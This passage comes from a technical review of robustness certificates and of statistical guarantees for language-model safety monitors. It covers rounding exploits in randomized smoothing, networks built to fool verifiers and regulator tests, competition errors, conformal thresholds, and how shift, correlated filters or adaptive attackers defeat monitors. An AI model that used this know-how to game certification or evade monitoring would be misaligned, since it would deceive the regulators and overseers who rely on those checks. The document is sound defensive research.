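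A classifier can test whether a number could have come from 0.824 by subtracting 0.824 and adding it back. For 0.012, the computer gets −0.812 and then 0.012 again. For 0.0123, it gets −0.8117, rounds that to −0.812, and then gets 0.012. The number has changed, so 0.0123 can't have come from 0.824.

In the real experiment, the pixel was 210/255, or 0.82, and the noise had σ = 0.5. Noisy copies of this pixel passed the test essentially every time, while noisy copies of a pixel with the value 0 passed 46% of the time and so lost the vote. The standard procedure certified that the label would stay the same within a radius of 1.26 around 0.82, or 1.9 with the exact binomial bound, but the label is different at 0, which is 0.82 away.

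The test becomes much more sensitive when applied to a whole picture, because the classifier can require all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR10 photo to pass. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for each photo in the test set. With σ = 1, smoothing certified a radius of 3.81. When they added 1/255 to 512 random values, the share of noisy copies that passed fell from nearly 100% to at most 20%. That change is a distance of only 0.09, so the certified radius was more than 40 times too large.

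Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce this classifier, but a dishonest company could build it on purpose. If the company knew which pictures a regulator would use, it could add the test for those pictures and run a normal network on everything else. Voráček and Hein compare this to the carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests. The smoothing theorem would still be true, and the standard procedure would produce the certificates.

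Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level and uses random integers to draw that level directly from the right probabilities, so the program never adds noise in a way that could leave traces in the last digits. In the one-pixel experiment, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is correct. The repair adds almost no time if the program draws the noise once and reuses it for all pictures, with each CIFAR10 photo taking 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for each photo, it takes 31.7 seconds. For the larger ImageNet photos, the time rises from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds with reused noise, and to 129 seconds with fresh noise.

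For the ordinary network, the old and new certificates were nearly identical. With σ = 0.5, both methods certified 50.2% of the photos at a radius of 0.5. Rounding may therefore have had little effect on published smoothing results, although agreement on a few networks doesn't prove this for all networks.

### Wrong verdicts in a competition

The attacks show that verifiers can be wrong, and an annual competition gives a better idea of how often they are wrong in normal use. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verifiers on thousands of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for correctly deciding whether the property holds and loses 150 for a wrong verdict.

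For most problems, nobody knows the correct verdict in advance. If two tools give different verdicts, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the property. The organizers run the network on this input. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that certified the property was wrong. If it isn't, the tool that supplied it gets the penalty.

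| Tool | Correct verdicts | Penalties | Penalties as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 0% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

The other three tools, Bright, NNV and N2v, had no penalties. Vibecheck came second overall, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI wrote most of the code.

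The penalties cover both false certificates, which are dangerous, and correct warnings without a valid counterexample, which are only a nuisance. Most of the errors by Agate, an early prototype, were probably of the second kind. In one set of problems it received 661 penalties, one fewer than the number of properties that other tools had shown to be false, and it never supplied a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received its only penalty on a problem that no other tool solved. Nobody could have refuted a certificate there, so the tool presumably supplied an invalid counterexample. The competition's totals don't separate the two kinds of error for the remaining tools.

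False certificates can also go unpenalized, because the organizers can catch one only if another tool finds a counterexample. On problems involving vision transformers, a type of image network, Act certified all 200 properties, while the next best tool certified 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 verdicts counted as correct. Act may have a better method for these networks, but it came tenth overall and was penalized on other problems. The competition can't show whether its 77 additional certificates are right.

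Vibecheck received no penalties in 3,108 verdicts, but we can't use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. The rule assumes that the verdicts are independent, and they aren't, because many of the problems share the same networks. The organizers may also have missed some errors.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the missing answers with test problems whose networks were trained to have counterexamples that the usual search methods don't find. Because these counterexamples are known, a false certificate can be recognized even if no other tool solves the problem. The paper reports that the problems exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

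The 2026 competition included 60 problems from this set. The best tool found valid counterexamples for 45 of them. NeuralSAT gave 27 correct verdicts and received 8 penalties, so 23% of its verdicts were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with 3.4% over the whole competition. Five tools each certified 14 properties, but only three (Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA) had no penalties. Ladner and colleagues still judged the verdicts by comparing tools, but they plan to explore using the known answers.

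Rounding makes some verdicts impossible to settle. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount. Suppose a property covers inputs up to 1, and the network first fails at 1.000001. A tool that certified the property would be right, but a counterexample at 1.000001 could also have counted as valid. In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to be exactly within the limits. If the network's output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property but didn't break it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organizers didn't penalize other tools for certifying the property. This is fair to the participants, but the penalties leave out some of the borderline cases where rounding matters most.

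### The arithmetic on the deployed machine

The competition runs every counterexample with one fixed version of one program, but a company may run the same network on different hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this difference undermines even verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. Such verifiers bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, so its output may lie outside those bounds.

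The order of operations alone can cause this, as it did for the sums in privacy libraries. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and subtracts first computes 1 as both the lower and upper bound, even though a machine that adds first gets 0.

A network can use this difference to behave well where the result is 1 and badly where it is 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic in this way, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect the bad behavior. They also argue that verifying a network under the arithmetic used in deployment takes much more computation, partly because some machines don't always add numbers in the same order.

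An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a switch, so the danger is greatest when a network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. Randomized smoothing is less exposed, because its theorem applies to any classifier, including one with rounding errors. If the company draws its samples on the same system it deploys, its test covers the rounding inside the network, but it needs new samples if it moves the network to other hardware.

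### Certificates with a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most verifiers supply no evidence for a certificate. A proof-producing verifier writes down its reasoning. In the example with the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the proof would list the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 and the inequalities that give a margin of at least 0.5 in each. A separate checker then uses exact fractions to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities follow. If a bug in the verifier's search produced a bad proof, the checker would reject it. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so there is less code to trust.

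The main drawback is the length of the proof. The number of cases can double with every ReLU the verifier has to split, so 30 splits could produce about a billion cases, although a good verifier avoids most of them. Ladner and colleagues cite three research projects on such proofs, one of them by developers of NeuralSAT, and describe requiring proofs in the competition as a "longer term goal". Users would still have to trust the checker and the program that translates the network into inequalities. A proof about exact arithmetic also doesn't answer the objection by Szász and colleagues.

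Another approach is to prove once that the certifier is correct, instead of producing a new proof for each picture. Tobler, Syeda and Murray did this with Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) defines a picture as robust if every input within a given distance of it gets the same label, and the certifier may report "Certified" only when this is true.

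The certifier uses a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change. If the gap is 3 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, the label is safe within a distance of 1.5. The bound applies to the whole network, so the program can compute it in advance and then do only a few simple calculations for each new picture.

This speed restricts the choice of network. Voráček and Hein estimate that for the deep networks common in smoothing, the product of the layers' limits is between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. With a gap of 10 and a limit of 10³⁰, the certified radius would be 10⁻²⁹, which is useless. The method therefore needs networks designed or trained to have a small limit. Rounding errors also grow little in such networks, and Voráček and Hein expect that a program could track them and adjust the certificate.

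The Dafny definition uses exact real numbers, so the proof doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Users also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the file containing the network's weights.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to make the verifier's arithmetic match the deployed program's. If a network uses only evenly spaced values for its weights and intermediate results, every exact sum is a multiple of some fixed step. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.005. Rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then removes the error, whatever the order of the operations. The verifier and the deployed program then compute the same function, but the developers have to train a network that works well with so few values.

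## Statistical guarantees for monitors of language models

An exact verifier needs a network small enough to analyze and a property that can be written as a formula. A monitor for a language model usually has neither, since nobody has a formula for "harmful", so its guarantee has to come from transcripts that people have labelled. The company with the 300 transcripts computed a bound on the miss rate of a finished monitor. With conformal calibration, a company first chooses an acceptable miss rate and then looks for a threshold that achieves it.

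### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

Suppose the monitor gives each transcript a score, higher for transcripts that look more harmful, and flags every transcript that scores at or above a threshold. The company collects n harmful transcripts that it did not use to build the monitor, ranks their scores, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

Here α is the highest acceptable miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 transcripts and an α of 1%, k is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold.

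This works because a new harmful transcript's score, which brings the total to 1,000, is equally likely to take any place in the ranking if the transcripts are exchangeable and no scores tie. The monitor misses the new transcript only if its score is below the tenth-lowest old score, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 1,000. The probability of this is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is never more than α. Ties can only lower the probability, because the monitor flags a transcript that scores exactly at the threshold.

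The proof holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then be so low that the monitor would flag about 99% of harmless transcripts too. If α is 1% and there are fewer than 99 harmful transcripts, k is zero, and the company can meet its target only by flagging everything.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a model's output as it is generated. A second model rates the output after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating crosses the threshold. They tested the miss-rate guarantee on solutions to mathematics problems, where a wrong answer counted as unsafe. The miss rate stayed within the limits they set, but strict limits led to many false alarms. They know of no earlier monitor for language models with a guaranteed miss rate.

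Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole outputs, which matters because errors add up over steps. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps interrupts 63% of harmless 100-step tasks, if steps are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists the deployed unit among the things an auditor should check before accepting a claim about a monitor for AI agents.

The same ranking argument can limit false alarms if the company calibrates on harmless examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tests this on language models that screen emails for phishing, where a false-alarm rate of 1% can send 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. Ordinary thresholds missed the 1% target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while conformal thresholds stayed within it. The n + 1 in the formula matters most when there are few examples. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness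 in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a threshold set from 25 examples without this correction achieved 85% against a target of 90%, while the conformal threshold achieved 92%. The difference disappeared with about 200 examples.

### What the 1% is an average of

The guarantee "misses at most 1%" applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected, because the proof treats both the new transcript and the 999 old ones as random. The threshold from any one set may miss more or less than 1% of harmful transcripts, though a reader will probably take the guarantee as a claim about the threshold in use.

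For independent transcripts with continuous scores, the threshold's miss rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Replacing each score with the share of all harmful transcripts that score below it turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the miss rate is the tenth-lowest of 999 such numbers. Its mean is 1%, but it exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and 1.6% for about one in twenty. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) traces the general result to work by Vovk in 2012.

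*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether the average guarantee is clinically relevant, since an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor results for later patients. A larger test set can reveal an unlucky threshold, but *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that it cannot compensate for a small calibration set.

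A stronger guarantee limits the chance of getting a bad threshold. The threshold's miss rate is above α exactly when fewer than k of the n calibration transcripts belong to the lowest-scoring share α of all harmful transcripts. The number that do is binomial, so

P(miss rate > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1)

With n = 999 and α = 1%, this probability is 46% for k = 10, 6.7% for k = 6 and 2.9% for k = 5. A company that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold must therefore use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. This lowers the average miss rate to 0.5% but causes more false alarms. Requiring 95% confidence also increases the smallest workable calibration set from 99 transcripts to 299.

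Schirmer and colleagues offer this version too, with a more cautious bound than the binomial one. Their guarantee holds, but their explanation skips a step that can be filled in. They compute a bound that holds with the chosen confidence for each threshold, and write that any threshold the rule selects inherits the guarantee. This is false in general, for the same reason that a team can't test twenty monitors and report the best one, but it is true here because the miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises. The rule can select too high a threshold only if the bound fails at the point where the true miss rate passes the limit, and that point doesn't depend on the data.

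Like the bound for the 300 transcripts, both versions limit only the average over harmful transcripts. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, joint calibration on answers about inventions and landmarks reached the target for the two categories together but not for each one separately. A company can calibrate separately for each category if it has enough examples.

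Without assumptions about what harmful transcripts look like, calibration can't guarantee that a monitor will catch each individual harmful transcript with 99% probability. This follows from a proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues that carries over to monitors. Any given transcript could be a harmful one too rare to appear in the calibration data, so the monitor would have to flag every possible transcript with 99% probability, including all the harmless ones.

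### Many transcripts from few templates

The binomial formula assumes independent transcripts. Suppose the company has 3,000 harmful transcripts, but its staff wrote them by rewording each of 100 attack templates 30 times. Noonan's main theorem gives the effect of such grouping on the spread of the miss rate. For groups of size m, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how strongly transcripts from the same template tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 15.5. The 3,000 transcripts then determine the threshold about as precisely as 3,000/15.5, or 194, independent ones. With a target of 1%, the miss rate would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points between calibration sets, compared with 0.2 for independent transcripts.

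Using the correlation between the scores themselves as ρ would be a mistake. In one of Noonan's examples, scores between 0 and 1 come in pairs that are equal half the time and sum to 1 the other half. The correlation between the scores is zero, but ρ is 4/9 at a cutoff that 90% of scores fall below. The value of ρ also changes with the cutoff. When Noonan drew about 1,000 sentences as whole documents, they were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

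The figure of 194 can't replace n in the binomial formula because it comes from a comparison of variances and is accurate only for a large number of templates. Noonan therefore gives a separate bound that holds for any dependence within groups. For a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 15,000 templates of equal size, so a company with 100 templates would have to flag everything.

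An easier solution is to keep one random transcript per template. If the templates are independent, the selected transcripts are too, and the binomial formula needs only 299 of them. With 100 templates, the company could use the lowest of the 100 scores as its threshold and claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 3%.

Researchers often check a conformal threshold by pooling the calibration and test data and splitting them again at random. This makes the new split exchangeable even if the original one was not. Noonan cites a system for recognizing names in text that had a target of 95%. It averaged 95.0% over 200 random splits but reached 90.6% on the original test set. The cause of the shortfall is unknown, but the random splits could not have revealed it.

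### Filters that fail together

Companies often run several filters in a row, so that a harmful output gets through only if all of them miss it. If three filters each miss 5% of harmful outputs and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of harmful outputs. Eslamimehr (2026) proves in *SAGE* that if nothing is known about how the misses are related, the best upper bound on the combined miss rate is the miss rate of the best single filter, which is still 5%.

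Eslamimehr's third bound covers the case in between. Suppose that a common cause defeats all the filters for at most a share γ of harmful outputs, and that the misses are independent otherwise. For example, three filters built on the same language model might all be unable to read text in a certain code. The joint miss rate is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × 0.05³

With a γ of 1%, this is 1.01%, about 80 times the figure for independent filters. Adding a fourth filter lowers it only to 1.0006%. In this model, a company can't certify a joint miss rate below γ, no matter how good its filters are or how many it uses. It has to make them less alike, for example by using different vendors and training data.

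Weaker dependence between filters also matters. If two filters each miss 5% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both filters miss 0.73% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent.

The bounds are correct, but someone has to measure γ to use them. A company could avoid γ by testing all three filters together and counting the harmful transcripts that get past all of them. By the rule of three, it would need 24,000 independent harmful transcripts with no joint misses to support a claimed joint miss rate of 0.0125%. Multiplying the filters' separate miss rates takes far less data, but the claim then rests mostly on the assumption that the filters miss independently.

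### When deployment differs from calibration

Exchangeability also fails when the harmful transcripts in deployment differ from the ones the company collected. *SConU* (2025) calibrated a question-answering method on one academic subject and tested it on another, and the error rate was well above its limit for some pairs of subjects. According to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), social pressure on a language model can have a similar effect. The citation checker mentioned above lost its guarantee when the false citations were harder to spot than the ones used for calibration. Recalibrating on citations from deployment restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations.

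Data leakage can also cause a mismatch, if developers train the monitor on the calibration data. In *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests a safety check for AI agents controlled through brain signals, this leakage raised the false acceptance rate from 5.3% to 9.1%, against a target of 5%.

A company that can limit the amount of shift can still bound the monitor's miss rate. If no kind of harmful transcript is more than five times as common in deployment as in the population used for calibration, a threshold with a miss rate of 1% in that population misses at most 5% in deployment. Eslamimehr assumes that the monitor misses every harmful transcript of an entirely new kind. If 2% of harmful transcripts are of new kinds, the total miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%. The company has to guess both the factor of five and the 2%, because they describe future transcripts.

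Attackers make a monitor's miss rate harder to predict. An attacker who tries 300 independent attacks, each with a 1% chance of getting through, has a 95% chance of at least one success, even if the data haven't shifted since the monitor was tested. One who learns which wordings get low scores can send only those, and the miss rate could then approach 100%. Any bound on the miss rate also covers only the activity that reaches the monitor.

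*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which is meant to guarantee control of the long-run average loss without assumptions about the data. The method adjusts to each loss as it occurs, so it suits tasks where failures soon become visible, but a monitor's misses usually do not.

### Guarantees that an answer is true

Researchers have also used conformal calibration to remove false statements from a model's answers. A method that Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024 splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. It guarantees that, with a probability such as 90%, every remaining claim is true.

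Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this method on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly for mathematics. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target, but the method then removed every claim from many more answers.

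A system could satisfy the guarantee by deleting every claim, because an empty answer contains nothing false and so counts as correct. Similarly, a monitor can avoid misses by flagging everything. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of nonempty answers and the accuracy among those. Some methods that let a model abstain can also satisfy their guarantees without giving an answer. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification*, an AI agent answers a question several times and the method returns a set of candidate answers. If the agent never produces the right answer, the set cannot contain it, and the guarantee holds only because abstaining counts as a success.

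The original guarantee also treats each claim separately, which *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) considers adequate for biographies but not for reasoning. Suppose a solution goes from x + 2 = 5 to x = 3 and then to x² = 9. If the filter deletes the middle step, the remaining claims are still true, but the argument has a gap. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to the order of the steps. This extension requires information about how the claims depend on each other, which may be unavailable in practice.

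### A proposal to certify AI systems by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators require a statistical certificate before a high-risk AI system goes into use. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then test the system and get a certificate only if an upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate. Setting the limit in public beforehand keeps a developer from choosing it after seeing the results.

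Their example is a car's emergency braking system that must recognize pedestrians. The developer takes images that the network classifies correctly and adds random disturbances such as glare. For each disturbed image, a program called RoMA records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these values and uses the curve to calculate the probability of a failure. A second program, gRoMA, averages the probabilities over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. According to this inequality, the true mean of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds their observed average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²).

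Levy and Perl borrow an acceptable failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from aviation and ask for 99% confidence. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. If the observed failure rate is zero, the inequality requires n = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The exact binomial bound needs far fewer tests:

| Failure rate to rule out with 99% confidence | Tests without a failure, exact bound | Tests without a failure, Hoeffding |
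|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million images a second, the exact test would take 77 minutes to certify a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, and the Hoeffding test would take about 73,000 years. The Hoeffding test takes longer because its margin of error is the same whether the observed failure rate is 0% or 50%, even though the observed rate varies much less when failures are rare. The exact test needs yes-or-no results, which the developer could get by disturbing each image once and recording whether the network fails. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and that using it could deny certificates to safe systems.

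Two other problems could make a certificate overstate a network's safety. The test starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out every pedestrian that the network misses without any disturbance. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear images could still pass. Also, the aviation limit is per hour, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image, the network would misread an image about once every 9,300 hours, though one misread image may not be enough to cause an accident.

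The margin from Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't cover errors in how well the normal curve fits the data. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the mean, where a realistic sample contains no data to check the fit. Levy and Perl report that the normal assumption often fails for language models when the disturbance is a typing error, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one such test, RoMA's estimate was off by only 0.17 percentage points. That error is small enough to compare two models, but it is 1.7 million times the failure rate in the braking example.

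When the data aren't normal, Levy and Perl suggest looking for a similar set of conditions in which they are. For language models, this could mean replacing words with synonyms instead of adding typos. The new certificate would then not cover typos, even if users make them often. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which are a main concern in monitoring. The braking example contains no measurements, so it shows how the procedure would work but not whether any real system could pass.

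### Known errors in published guarantees

Nobody appears to have measured how often papers with conformal or similar guarantees for language models contain errors. The known cases come from authors who corrected themselves and from researchers who tested or extended a competing method, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Schirmer and colleagues found an error in the guarantee of e-valuator, an earlier method that is supposed to limit false alarms, while comparing it with their own monitor. After each step, e-valuator computes how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. In a successful run, the expected value of this ratio is 1, and by a theorem the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. But the true probabilities are unknown, so e-valuator estimates the ratio from data, and the theorem doesn't cover the estimate.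 In tests with the language model Mistral-7B, the false-alarm rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. A second version of e-valuator, which sets its threshold on separate data, stayed within both limits.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts when an AI agent will fail at a task. Its code also contained an error. One version of the monitor sorts each point of a run into one of a few states with fixed risk scores, so many runs tie. To keep ties from raising alarms, the program set the threshold at the smallest representable number above a calibration score. But it compared scores in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounded the threshold back down to that score. All the tied runs then raised alarms, which made both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate too high in several experiments.

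Once the comparison was corrected, 25 of the 48 trained monitors raised no alarms. A related experiment in the same paper shows why. The limit on false alarms allowed at most 12 of 136 successful calibration runs to score above the threshold, but at least 15 reached the highest-risk state, so the threshold had to be set where even that state raised no alarm. In a monitor with a guaranteed miss rate, a similar error could cause the monitor to miss harmful transcripts. If 50 of 999 harmful transcripts share the lowest score, a monitor that flags only scores above the tenth-lowest, instead of at or above it, misses all 50, or about 5%.

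The best documented errors in a conformal guarantee concern image classifiers. In 2022 Gendler and colleagues combined conformal calibration with randomized smoothing, so that a set of possible labels would contain the right one even after an attack on the image. Their theorem assumed exact smoothed scores, but their program estimated them from random samples. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) pointed out that the guarantee was invalid in practice without a bound on the sampling error. Two of the four original authors co-wrote this correction.

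*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) found a separate mistake in the same paper's second theorem. The theorem says that the probability of including the right label is at least τ, but that probability is a fixed number, while τ depends on the calibration data. This is like claiming that a city's average income is at least the income of a randomly chosen resident. The proof used a lemma that holds only if τ is fixed in advance.

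The 2024 correction restored a valid guarantee by allowing for the sampling error, but it made the label sets larger. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often produces trivial sets, which include so many labels that the user learns almost nothing from them.

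## Statistical theorems and code that computers have checked

A proof assistant would have caught the mistake with τ, because Lean won't apply a lemma about a fixed number to a number that depends on the data. So far, computers have checked few guarantees for monitors, but a growing part of the statistics behind those guarantees.

Some of the early work was on generalization bounds, which limit how much more often a model errs on new cases than on the data used to choose it. Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart verified such bounds in Coq in 2019. The simplest one applies when a team builds several monitors and reports the best. For N monitors built before the test and n independent harmful transcripts, the chance that any monitor's true miss rate exceeds its observed one by t or more is at most N × e^(−2nt²). With 20 monitors and 3,000 transcripts, this chance is at most 5% at t = 0.032.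 The team can therefore pick any of the 20 and add 3.2 percentage points to its observed miss rate to get an upper limit on its true miss rate, with 95% confidence. With only one monitor, it would have to add 2.2 points.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof of a theorem about debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a weaker judge decides. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 if its defender argues honestly, and rejects a false one with probability at least 3/5 if its opponent does. Irving said it only mattered that these probabilities were above 1/2. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would then be right about 98% of the time. Irving called the theorem fairly simple. It is about idealized debaters, so it doesn't show how real language models would behave.

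### A library of learning theory

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presents a library that translates central parts of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well models do on new data, into Lean. The library has about 30,000 lines of code and more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas.

One part of the library limits how far a quantity computed from many random inputs can stray from its mean. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables and a function f changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

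P(f is at least t away from its mean) ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2L²))

With L = 1, f differs from its average by 3 or more at most 2.2% of the time, whether it has ten inputs or a million. Another part of the library, Dudley's theorem, bounds the largest of many related random errors using the number of small balls needed to cover the set of models. The library then combines the two results to bound the error of least-squares regression.

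People planned the proofs and split them into small lemmas, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the Lean code. The AI proved about 15% of the results alone, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a complete written proof. A person had to step in for the remaining 15%. The work took about 500 hours of supervision. Loose instructions failed about 70% of the time, and detailed ones about 15%.

Repeating the same instructions almost never helped. One proof took four versions because the plan applied Fatou's lemma, which requires a nonnegative function, to t log t, which is negative between 0 and 1. Adding 1/e to the function fixed this, because t log t never falls below −1/e.

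The AI reviewed its own work several times but missed three false statements, which people later disproved with counterexamples. One relied on a limit on how many more balls are needed to cover a set when their radius is ε instead of 2ε. No general limit exists. A single ball of radius 1.2 covers a space of m points that are all 1 apart, but covering it with balls of radius 0.6 takes m of them. Another statement offered two alternatives that were both false for some parameter values. The third used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which works if the curve only falls from the rectangle's height. The curve x(1 − x) starts at height 0, so its rectangle has no area, but the area under the curve from 0 to 1 is 1/6.

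Zhang and colleagues present these three cases as examples of what they consider the most dangerous failure, a successful proof of a false statement. But they also report that the AI kept leaving steps unproved in each case, and Lean would not have accepted a complete proof of any of the statements, so the errors mainly wasted time. A true statement that is weaker than it looks is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof.

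One formal theorem in the library seems to be weaker than the paper's description of it. According to the paper, the error of least-squares regression is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), where n is the number of data points, σ the noise level, r the rank of the input data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A reader will assume that the constants are the same for every dataset, but in the printed Lean version they can depend on the dataset, on n and on the estimator. For any given n, someone could then choose C₁ so large that the bound almost always holds, so the formal theorem doesn't show that the error shrinks as n grows. The proof probably supplies fixed constants, in which case moving "there are constants" to the start of the theorem would fix the problem. The bound for f and Dudley's theorem don't have this problem, because their constants are explicit.

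Zhang and colleagues also had to add conditions in Lean that textbooks usually leave out. For example, when a set has no upper limit, Lean can return a default value of 0 for that limit, so their main error bound requires the relevant set to be bounded. This condition and most of the others are easy to meet in practice.

### From a theorem on false discoveries to verified code

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) followed one guarantee from a Lean theorem to code. The guarantee is meant for AI systems that test many scientific hypotheses in a row, but would also suit a company that keeps testing whether changes improve its monitor. It limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. Using a p-value threshold of 0.05 for every test doesn't keep this rate at 5%; in a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses,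 a tenth of them true, 41% of the findings were false.

A method called LORD treats the target rate α as a budget. It starts with an amount W₀ and adds α − W₀ after each discovery. The threshold for test t is

αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋ₛ, summed over the times s of earlier discoveries

where the γ's are fixed weights that add up to at most 1. With α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.005 and weights that begin 0.0535 and 0.0116, the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. If the first test yields a discovery, the second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535, or about 0.0025. A second p-value of 0.048 would have passed at 0.05 but fails here. In the simulation, LORD reduced the share of false findings to 1.1%, but it found only 29% of the real effects, compared with 64% for the fixed threshold.

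The Lean proof uses the fact that, if there is no real effect, a valid p-value falls at or below αₜ with probability αₜ. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore the expected sum of the thresholds in tests without a real effect. Lean also checked that LORD's thresholds never add up to more than α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none. So the expected number of false discoveries is at most α times the expected number of discoveries, counting a run with no discoveries as having one.

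This is a limit on the marginal FDR, which can be much lower than the FDR. Suppose half of all research projects report one finding, which is false, and the other half report 99 findings, all true. The average project then has 0.5 false findings out of 50, so the marginal FDR is 1%. But the FDR, which is the average share of a project's findings that are false, is 50%. Lean checked a limit on the FDR itself only for thresholds that don't depend on earlier results, and LORD's thresholds do depend on them. Giving each hypothesis its own test data, as Sargsyan's design requires, makes the p-values independent, but the thresholds still depend on earlier results. For LORD as it actually runs, the FDR limit still relies on a pen-and-paper proof that Javanmard and Montanari published in 2018.

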